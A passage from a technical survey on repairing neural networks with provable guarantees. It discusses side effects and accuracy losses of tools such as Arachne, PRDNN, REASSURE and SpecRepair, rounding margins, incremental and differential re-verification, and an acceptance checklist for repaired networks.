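NeuRecover's results varied a lot between runs, particularly on digits, so the exact ratios mean little.

You et al. also tried running the original and repaired networks together, for example by averaging their scores. This reduced the side effects on robustness, fairness and correct answers, and kept accuracy relatively high. It would be a poor fit for provable repair, though, because the combined output can violate the property that the repair enforced. For example, if an output must be at most 0.5, and the original network gives 0.8 and the repaired one gives 0.5, the average is 0.65.

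### Which answers break

In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues examined which individual images a repair fixes or breaks. They applied Arachne to classifiers of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. They repaired each classifier's three most frequent confusions separately, which gave nine repaired networks. One of these repairs targeted the 175 CIFAR-10 cats labelled as dogs.

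The repairs probably introduced more errors than they fixed. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers trimmed the larger group to match the smaller. This left 402 fixed and 402 unfixed errors, and 580 correct answers that the repairs broke and 580 that they didn't. Most errors stay wrong and most correct answers stay right after a repair, so the fixed and broken groups were presumably the smaller ones, and 402 and 580 their full sizes. Arachne had used the same test images for the repair, so the new errors were on images it had already seen.

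The images that the network misclassified only after repair were mostly ones it had already been unsure about, with its probability spread over several classes. The images that repair corrected were mostly low-confidence errors, while confident errors usually remained.

The researchers then trained simple models to predict both outcomes from the original network's probabilities and loss. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random image that had the outcome above a random one that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average score was 0.931 for breaks and 0.768 for fixes, so breaks were easier to predict than fixes, at least for Arachne.

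The study predicts the damage but doesn't try to prevent it. A provable repair could try to do so by adding the least certain correct answers to its list of constraints, as WARP does with its second list of inputs.

### Requiring that nothing breaks

Some customers don't accept any new errors. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at the technology company Fujitsu to meet this requirement. They trained a 28-layer network to sort car images into seven classes, using 10,186 images that Fujitsu had collected with security applications in mind.

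They used a simplified version of NeuRecover, which several of them had helped develop. It has no guarantee. It picks a small number of weights that affect the failures more than the correct answers, then searches for new values that maximize a score. Apart from a term for the loss, the score is

share of failures fixed + α × share of correct answers kept

The number α sets the penalty for breaking images the network already classifies correctly, but the penalty per image also depends on how many of these images there are. With α = 6 and 500 correct images, breaking one lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012. If there are 50 failures, fixing one raises the score by 0.02, so breaking one image to fix another gives a net increase. With 1,000 correct images, breaking one lowers the score by only 0.006, so fixing one failure raises the score even if it breaks three correct images. In the Fujitsu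 tests, doubling the number of correct images did increase the number broken, and the researchers give the same explanation.

They also tried a stricter rule that sets the score to zero if any correct image breaks. In all, they tried 66 combinations of settings with ten runs each, on three repair tasks:

| Task | Overall accuracy kept | No correct image broken |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No |
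| Front and rear views | Yes | Yes, with a small gain in accuracy |
| Front and rear views, rare in training but common later | Yes | Yes, with an even smaller gain |

These settings broke the fewest images and took a long search to find, so an engineer should expect a first attempt to break more.

When the researchers required that every correctly classified image in the training and test data stay correct, the repair fixed at most one image. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

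Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that preventing new errors on unseen data is inherently difficult. Provable repair has the same difficulty. A linear program can require the repaired network to keep its correct answers on a list of inputs, which is a firmer guarantee than a score, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the list.

### How to read a drawdown figure

Drawdown on a set of inputs is the share that the repair broke minus the share that it incidentally fixed. A drawdown of 1 point can mean that the repair broke 1% of the inputs and fixed none, or that it broke 13% and fixed 12%. Reporting both shares is much more useful than reporting only the drawdown. The choice of inputs, their number and the method used for comparison matter just as much.

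The ACAS Xu accuracies that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report for SpecRepair measure agreement with the original network on random inputs, so they can't be used to tell whether the repair made the network more or less accurate. For example, if the original is right on 95% of inputs and the two networks agree on 99.5%, the repaired network could be right on anywhere from 94.5% to 95.5%.

SpecRepair also retrained the ACAS Xu networks on random inputs labelled by the original network, so it trained them directly on what the test measures. This is a sensible way to preserve behaviour, but it gives SpecRepair an advantage over tools that never used such samples.

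Even 99.5% agreement allows large changes. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200. Property 2 covers about 8% of the distance range and 5% of each speed range, or roughly 0.02% of the input space. If the random inputs covered the whole space, the 0.5% on which the networks disagree is about 25 times as large as the region the repair was supposed to correct. Real encounters aren't spread evenly over that space, so the disagreements could matter more or less than their share suggests.

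**Small test sets give imprecise estimates of accuracy loss.** *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* measured drawdown in its SqueezeNet experiment on about 500 photographs, so its best result, 1.1 points, is a net loss of five or six images. Suppose a repair causes 15 new errors on 500 images and corrects nine old ones, a net loss of 1.2 points. The margin of error from sampling is about 1.9 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small gain to a loss of about 3 points. Choosing the best of ten layers on the same photographs also biases the measured loss downward.

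**Narrow input sets can also miss newly broken inputs.** The same paper's ACAS Xu repair broke none of 5,466 inputs. With 95% confidence, the true rate of broken inputs is below about one in 1,800, but only in the small area the inputs apparently came from.

A repair that fixes few errors can have little or no drawdown. In the SqueezeNet experiment, a cautious form of fine-tuning changed one layer and stopped once accuracy on a held-out quarter of the images began to fall. Its drawdown was between −0.7 and 0 points, lower than that of any provable repair, but the network then classified at most 28% of the listed photographs correctly, compared with 18.6% before the repair. GenMuNN also kept its accuracy by repairing little.

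A repair tool looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. The fine-tuning that lost 8 to 15 points on SqueezeNet used settings from "a small manual search" and trained only on the repair list, without the original training data. The foggy-line and REASSURE experiments showed that a better learning rate or the original training data can improve such a baseline by many points. A fair comparison includes the original data where it exists and tunes the settings on separate images.

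**A repair can badly damage one class while barely changing average accuracy.** The roughly 500 SqueezeNet photographs cover nine classes, with about 50 to 55 in each. If a repair caused ten new errors in one class and none elsewhere, accuracy would fall by nearly 20 points in that class but only 2 overall. The traffic-sign data that Ishimoto and colleagues used have 43 classes and 12,630 test images. If 60 of those images showed one sign and the repaired network could no longer recognize it, overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point.

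Overall accuracy can also hide whether a repair removed the fault it targeted. *Arachne* (2019) points out that retraining judged by overall accuracy may raise the accuracy but leave the unwanted behaviour in place. Counting fixed and broken inputs separately for each class exposes both problems, as does checking how often the repaired network gives each answer.

### The losses side by side

The table lists the main results from the tool developers' own experiments. The last column rates how reliable each measurement is. "Strong" means the test used thousands of ordinary labelled inputs that were not used in the repair. "Fair" means it used labelled data with one notable limitation, and "weak" means the figure could be far from the true loss.

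| Experiment | Network inputs | Repaired | Accuracy lost, in points | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS turn rule | 3 | 87 linear regions | REASSURE 0.1, PRDNN 12.3 | Fair: one small network |
| ACAS Xu property 2, retraining | 5 | Whole input set | SpecRepair 0.5, nRepair 12.4 | Weak: agreement on random inputs |
| ACAS Xu property 2, patches | 5 | Known violations | PatchPro 0, REASSURE 85.1 | Weak: agreement on 5,000 inputs |
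| ACAS Xu property 8 | 5 | 10 flat slices | PRDNN 0 | Weak: narrow set |
| ACAS Xu, five properties | 5 | 24 boxes | APRNN 0.60, PRDNN 0.45 | Fair: 283.8 million points, but only property violations count |
| Robust digits | 784 | 1, 10 or 25 neighbourhoods | SpecRepair 1.8, 4.7, 4.3 | Strong, but only three successes with 25 |
| Robust digits, patches | 784 | Up to 1,000 neighbourhoods | PatchPro 0 | Strong |
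| Clean-to-foggy digits | 784 | 100 lines | PRDNN 2.4 or 5.9, by layer | Strong |
| Foggy digits, three networks | 784 | 100 images | APRNN 1.3–2.7, PRDNN 2.1–9.6, REASSURE 0 | Strong |
| Digits, GELU network | 784 | 1, 10 or 100 images | APRNN 0.05, 13.2, 42.2 | Strong |
| Digits, 15 corruptions | 784 | 100 images each | ProRepair 0.7, PRDNN 2.5, APRNN 2.9, REASSURE 0 | Fair: average includes mild corruptions |
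| Misclassified digits | 784 | 100 images | REASSURE gained 1.0, PRDNN lost 1.9 | Weak: repaired images are in the test set |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1 neighbourhood | SpecRepair gained 11.0 | Weak: original probably undertrained |
| AlexNet photographs | About 150,000 | 50 images | REASSURE 1.8, PRDNN 14.2 | Fair: one network |
| SqueezeNet photographs | About 150,000 | 752 images | PRDNN 5.3 | Weak: 500 images, best layer |
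| ResNet152 photographs | About 150,000 | 50 images | APRNN 1.33 in the paper, 3.15 in its released output | Weak: figures disagree |
| ViT-B/16 photographs | About 150,000 | 2,000 images | PRoViT 0.12 | Fair: one network |

The table shows the smallest accuracy losses for networks with few inputs, but it can't establish a trend, because the results for five inputs and 784 inputs come from different kinds of test. None of the ACAS Xu figures is a strong measurement, because no experiment scored the repaired networks against correct advisories.

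Accuracy after repair was lower on CIFAR-10 than on digits, mostly because the CIFAR-10 network started at 58.6% and the digit network at 97.8%. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest, based on this difference, that higher input dimension limits repair. SpecRepair's success rate is better evidence for their view. It repaired all 100 digit cases and 88 of the 100 CIFAR-10 cases, although the two networks also differed in structure.

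The effect of the number of repaired inputs is clearer within a single experiment, though it depends on the method. APRNN's accuracy loss on the GELU network rose steeply between one repaired image and 100. SpecRepair's accuracy loss rose between 1 and 10 neighbourhoods and then levelled off, probably because it keeps training on the original data. Patches lost almost no accuracy on digits at any length.

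Across experiments, the number of inputs repaired is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a network loses. Fixing a network's errors on 2,000 photographs with PRoViT lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, while fixing errors on 50 with PRDNN lowered it by 14.2 points. Much of the difference is probably due to which layer the tool edits, since PRoViT changes only the last one.

Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how common the repaired fault is. Using 100 foggy lines, PRDNN's repair of the second layer gained 42.9 points of accuracy on foggy digits and lost 2.4 on clear ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy if more than 2.4/(42.9 + 2.4), or about 5%, of the digits in use are foggy. The repair of the third layer gained slightly more on foggy digits but lost 5.9 points on clear ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 11% are foggy. The published results for ACAS Xu don't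 include the figures needed for this calculation, which are how often aircraft meet the conditions that the property covers and how often the changed advisories elsewhere are wrong.

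## Verifying the repaired network again

A repaired network can keep its accuracy and still violate a property that the original network satisfied. A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so changing them voids the earlier proofs, even for properties unrelated to the repair. (ACAS Xu uses separate networks, so repairing one leaves the proofs for the other 44 intact.)

The small network f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) never outputs more than 0 for x between 0 and 2, so it satisfies the property that the output must be at most 0.5. The repair that changed its output weights to −1.6 and 4.4 breaks this property because the LP's guarantee covered only x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, and the output at x = 2 rose to 1.2.

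### Rounding the repaired weights

The guarantee also applies only to the weights that the solver returned, and the deployed network may store different ones. Suppose its number format allows only multiples of 1/32 (0.03125). The repair met both requirements with no room to spare, and rounding breaks the one at x = 0.5:

| | Output weights | f(0.5), allowed −1 to −0.8 | f(1.5), allowed −0.2 to 0 |
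|---|---|---|---|
| Repair without a margin | −1.6 and 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| The same, rounded | −1.59375 and 4.40625 | −0.797 (violation) | −0.188 |
| Repair with a margin | −1.62 and 4.54 | −0.81 | −0.16 |
| The same, rounded | −1.625 and 4.53125 | −0.813 | −0.172 |

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or 1/64. At x = 0.5 the hidden units produce 0.5 and 0, so the output moves by at most 0.5/64, about 0.008. At x = 1.5 they produce 1.5 and 0.5, so the output moves by at most 2/64, about 0.031. The last two rows come from an LP with margins of 0.01 and 0.04, which exceed these changes whichever way the weights round. The margins increase the total weight change only from 4 to 4.16.

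In general, the margin for an edited output layer is half the rounding step times the sum of the absolute values entering the layer, plus another half step if the bias is rounded too. This margin can be large for a wide layer. With 768 values averaging 0.5 in absolute value and a step of 0.001, each score can move by 0.19, and the gap between two classes by 0.38. Real rounding errors partly cancel, so a smaller margin often works, but then the rounded network has to be verified again.

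A margin can also make the LP unsolvable when a repair exists. If weights must be multiples of 1/4, f(1.5) would need a margin of 0.25 on both sides of an allowed range only 0.2 wide. Yet the weights −1.75 and 5, both multiples of 1/4, give allowed outputs of −0.875 and −0.125. Wurm recommends documenting whether a repair tool rounds a real-number solution or searches the allowed weights directly.

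The repair can make rounding coarser. Many 8-bit formats divide the range from zero to a layer's largest weight into 127 steps. In the small network, the repair raised the largest output weight from 1 to 4.4, so the step would grow from 0.008 to 0.035 for every weight in that layer.

Quantizing the whole network adds error at every layer. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) computes bounds on how far the quantized network's outputs can be from the original's over a region of inputs. The bounds cover error from both rounding and clamping, which cuts off values outside the format's range. An engineer could use such a bound to set the margin for a repair, but would have to recompute it afterwards because the repair changes the weights.

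### Starting from the old search tree

Verifying every property from scratch after each edit is slow. Incremental verification saves time by reusing work from the old network. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present a tool called IVAN that starts from the old branch-and-bound search tree:

1. Save the tree of subproblems from the old network's verification, with the lower bound on the satisfaction function f at each one.
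2. Remove the splits that barely raised the bound.
3. Compute new bounds, with the new weights, for the subproblems at the ends of the remaining branches.
4. Split any subproblem that is still unproved, favouring units whose splits worked well on the old network.

In the paper's small example, a fresh search computes nine bounds, while IVAN computes three and needs no new splits.

The subproblems at the leaves of the tree together cover the whole input set, and IVAN checks each of them on the new network. A poorly chosen tree therefore wastes time but can't cause a false proof.

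The table shows IVAN's speed-up over the same verifier starting from scratch. The first two columns are for networks quantized to 16 and 8 bits, and the others for networks with random changes to every weight. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
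| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN's speedups come mostly from hard queries. In the best case, it cut the time for a query from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, but it was slightly slower on easy queries. The baseline for the image networks solves linear programs on a CPU, so a fast GPU verifier might beat IVAN even when starting from scratch.

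IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, so it suits weight edits and retraining but not patches, which add units. Ugare and colleagues mention repair as a use but didn't test it. A repair can differ a lot from quantization because it may leave most weights alone and change a few drastically, as when the small network's second output weight went from 1 to 4.4.

They prove that the old tree still works after an edit to the last layer if the edit's length is below a limit. For a property of a single output, this limit is the smallest lower bound on f in the tree divided by the largest Euclidean length of the values entering the last layer. In the small network, the smallest bound for the property that the output is at most 0.5 is 0.5. The values entering the last layer are largest at x = 2, where they are 2 and 1 and have a length of 2.24, so the limit is 0.22.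 The repair's edit has a length of 3.45, so it's not surprising that the property failed.

The old tree is probably least useful for the property that the repair targeted, because an early-exit verifier stopped at a counterexample and left some branches unexplored. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a newer incremental method by Zhang and colleagues that estimates which parts of the old tree are likely to contain counterexamples to decide which ones to visit.

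### Why learned conflicts don't survive a weight edit

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses a different part of the old search. Like NeuralSAT, its method records conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that can't contain a violation. In later queries, a solver for logical formulas uses these conflicts to discard subproblems and work out the states of other units.

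They added this to the verifier Marabou. Marabou then took an average of 234 seconds instead of 316 to find how much change to an image a digit classifier tolerates, a speed-up of 1.35. It also took 44 seconds instead of 84 on queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, a speed-up of 1.92. Marabou splits these queries into smaller input regions when they time out.

Reusing conflicts from an earlier query is sound only if the later query concerns the same network and its input set and set of forbidden outputs each lie within the earlier query's. The docking queries came from a retraining loop, but conflicts were reused only when a query was split into smaller pieces, never for the next round's network.

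Suppose the small network's output must be at most −0.3 for x between 0.4 and 0.8. The second hidden unit, ReLU(x − 1), is always off in this range, so the verifier can record "second unit on" as a conflict. Suppose a repair then changes that unit to ReLU(2x − 1), which turns on at x = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the output becomes −0.2, which violates the bound. A verifier that kept the old conflict would discard every input above 0.5 and wrongly report that the property holds.

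This conflict would remain valid if only the output weights changed, because it depends only on the input set and the hidden layer. Other conflicts depend on the output, and the method doesn't record the reason for each one. An engineer could recompute the bound for each old conflict on the new network and keep those that still hold, but Elsaleh and colleagues didn't test this. Until someone does, it is safer to discard the old conflicts and collect new ones for the repaired network's own queries.

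### Verifying the difference between the networks

Differential verification bounds how much the new network's output can differ from the old one's. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results works badly, even for identical networks. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that one single-network verifier couldn't prove two identical networks equal and that another timed out after several hours.

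Suppose a value h between 0 and 2 enters a unit, and the repair changes its weight from 1 to 1.01. Separate bounds put the old result between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.02, so the difference could be anywhere from −2 to 2.02. But the difference is exactly 0.01h, which is at most 0.02. In later layers, it has two parts:

new weight × difference in the incoming value + change in weight × old incoming value

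Differential tools add these up layer by layer and use separate rules for the ReLUs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such tool, VeryDiff. When proving that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a set amount, VeryDiff had a median speed-up over other tools of more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300 times. VeryDiff refines its answer only by splitting the input set, so it isn't guaranteed to settle every query.

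Differential verification needs the original and repaired networks to have the same depth and similar weights. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) likewise describes differential bounds as tighter when the two networks have similar architectures and weights. No published test covers repaired networks. Because a repair has to change the output somewhere, the method makes sense for the input sets of properties the repair did not target.

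A bound on how much a repair changes a network's output can extend an old proof to the repaired network. Suppose a verifier has proved that an ACAS Xu network's clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,450 over the inputs of property 1, where the limit is 1,500. If the repair raises the score by at most 30 on those inputs, the repaired network still satisfies the property. A verifier that stops once it has proved the limit of 1,500 doesn't provide this margin, so the engineer has to request the tighter bound.

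Similar scores don't guarantee the same class, since a tiny change can reverse a near-tie. Teuber and colleagues found that differential bounds didn't help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class, but did help when the proof covered only inputs on which the old network is confident. At 90% confidence, the old network's top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the repair moves each score by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2 and the class stays the same. VeryDiff certified 327% more such queries than α,β-CROWN.

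Two common repairs may not need a special tool:

- A REASSURE patch is added to the original output, so the difference is the patch itself. An ordinary verifier can check whether the patch is zero outside the intended area, which would also expose a gate that is too gradual.
- An edit to the last layer changes the output by the weight changes times the hidden values. In the small network the difference is −0.6·ReLU(x) + 3.4·ReLU(x − 1), a network of the same size as the original. It reaches 2.2 at x = 2, which is where the repair did its damage.

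### An acceptance list

These checks run roughly from fastest to slowest, so a bad repair usually fails early. All of them use the rounded weights. If a check fails and the weights change again, the engineer has to start over from the first one.

1. **Replay the old counterexamples.** Run every counterexample from this repair and earlier ones on the deployed software. This takes seconds and catches rounding problems and later repairs that undo earlier ones.
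2. **Search for new counterexamples.** Use a gradient attack and a sampling-based falsifier, since either can miss violations that the other finds. Start some searches at the edges of the repaired regions, where the guarantee stops. Then run a complete verifier on the repaired property over its whole input set. Add any new counterexample to the list for step 1.
3. **Re-prove the old properties.** Begin with those that the old network satisfied by the smallest margin, because a small change is most likely to break them. Try a bound on the difference if the old margins are available, then IVAN for a weight edit, and a fresh run for whatever is left.
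4. **Check accuracy by class.** Count the newly correct and newly wrong answers in each class separately, on inputs that the repair didn't use.
5. **Record what remains unproved.** List the timeouts, the violations that the developers chose to accept, and the parts of each input set without a proof. For each proof, note the exact weight file, the verifier's version and the arithmetic it assumed. A recorded timeout, like the one on property 7 of ACAS Xu, shows the next engineer where to look when a faster verifier is available.
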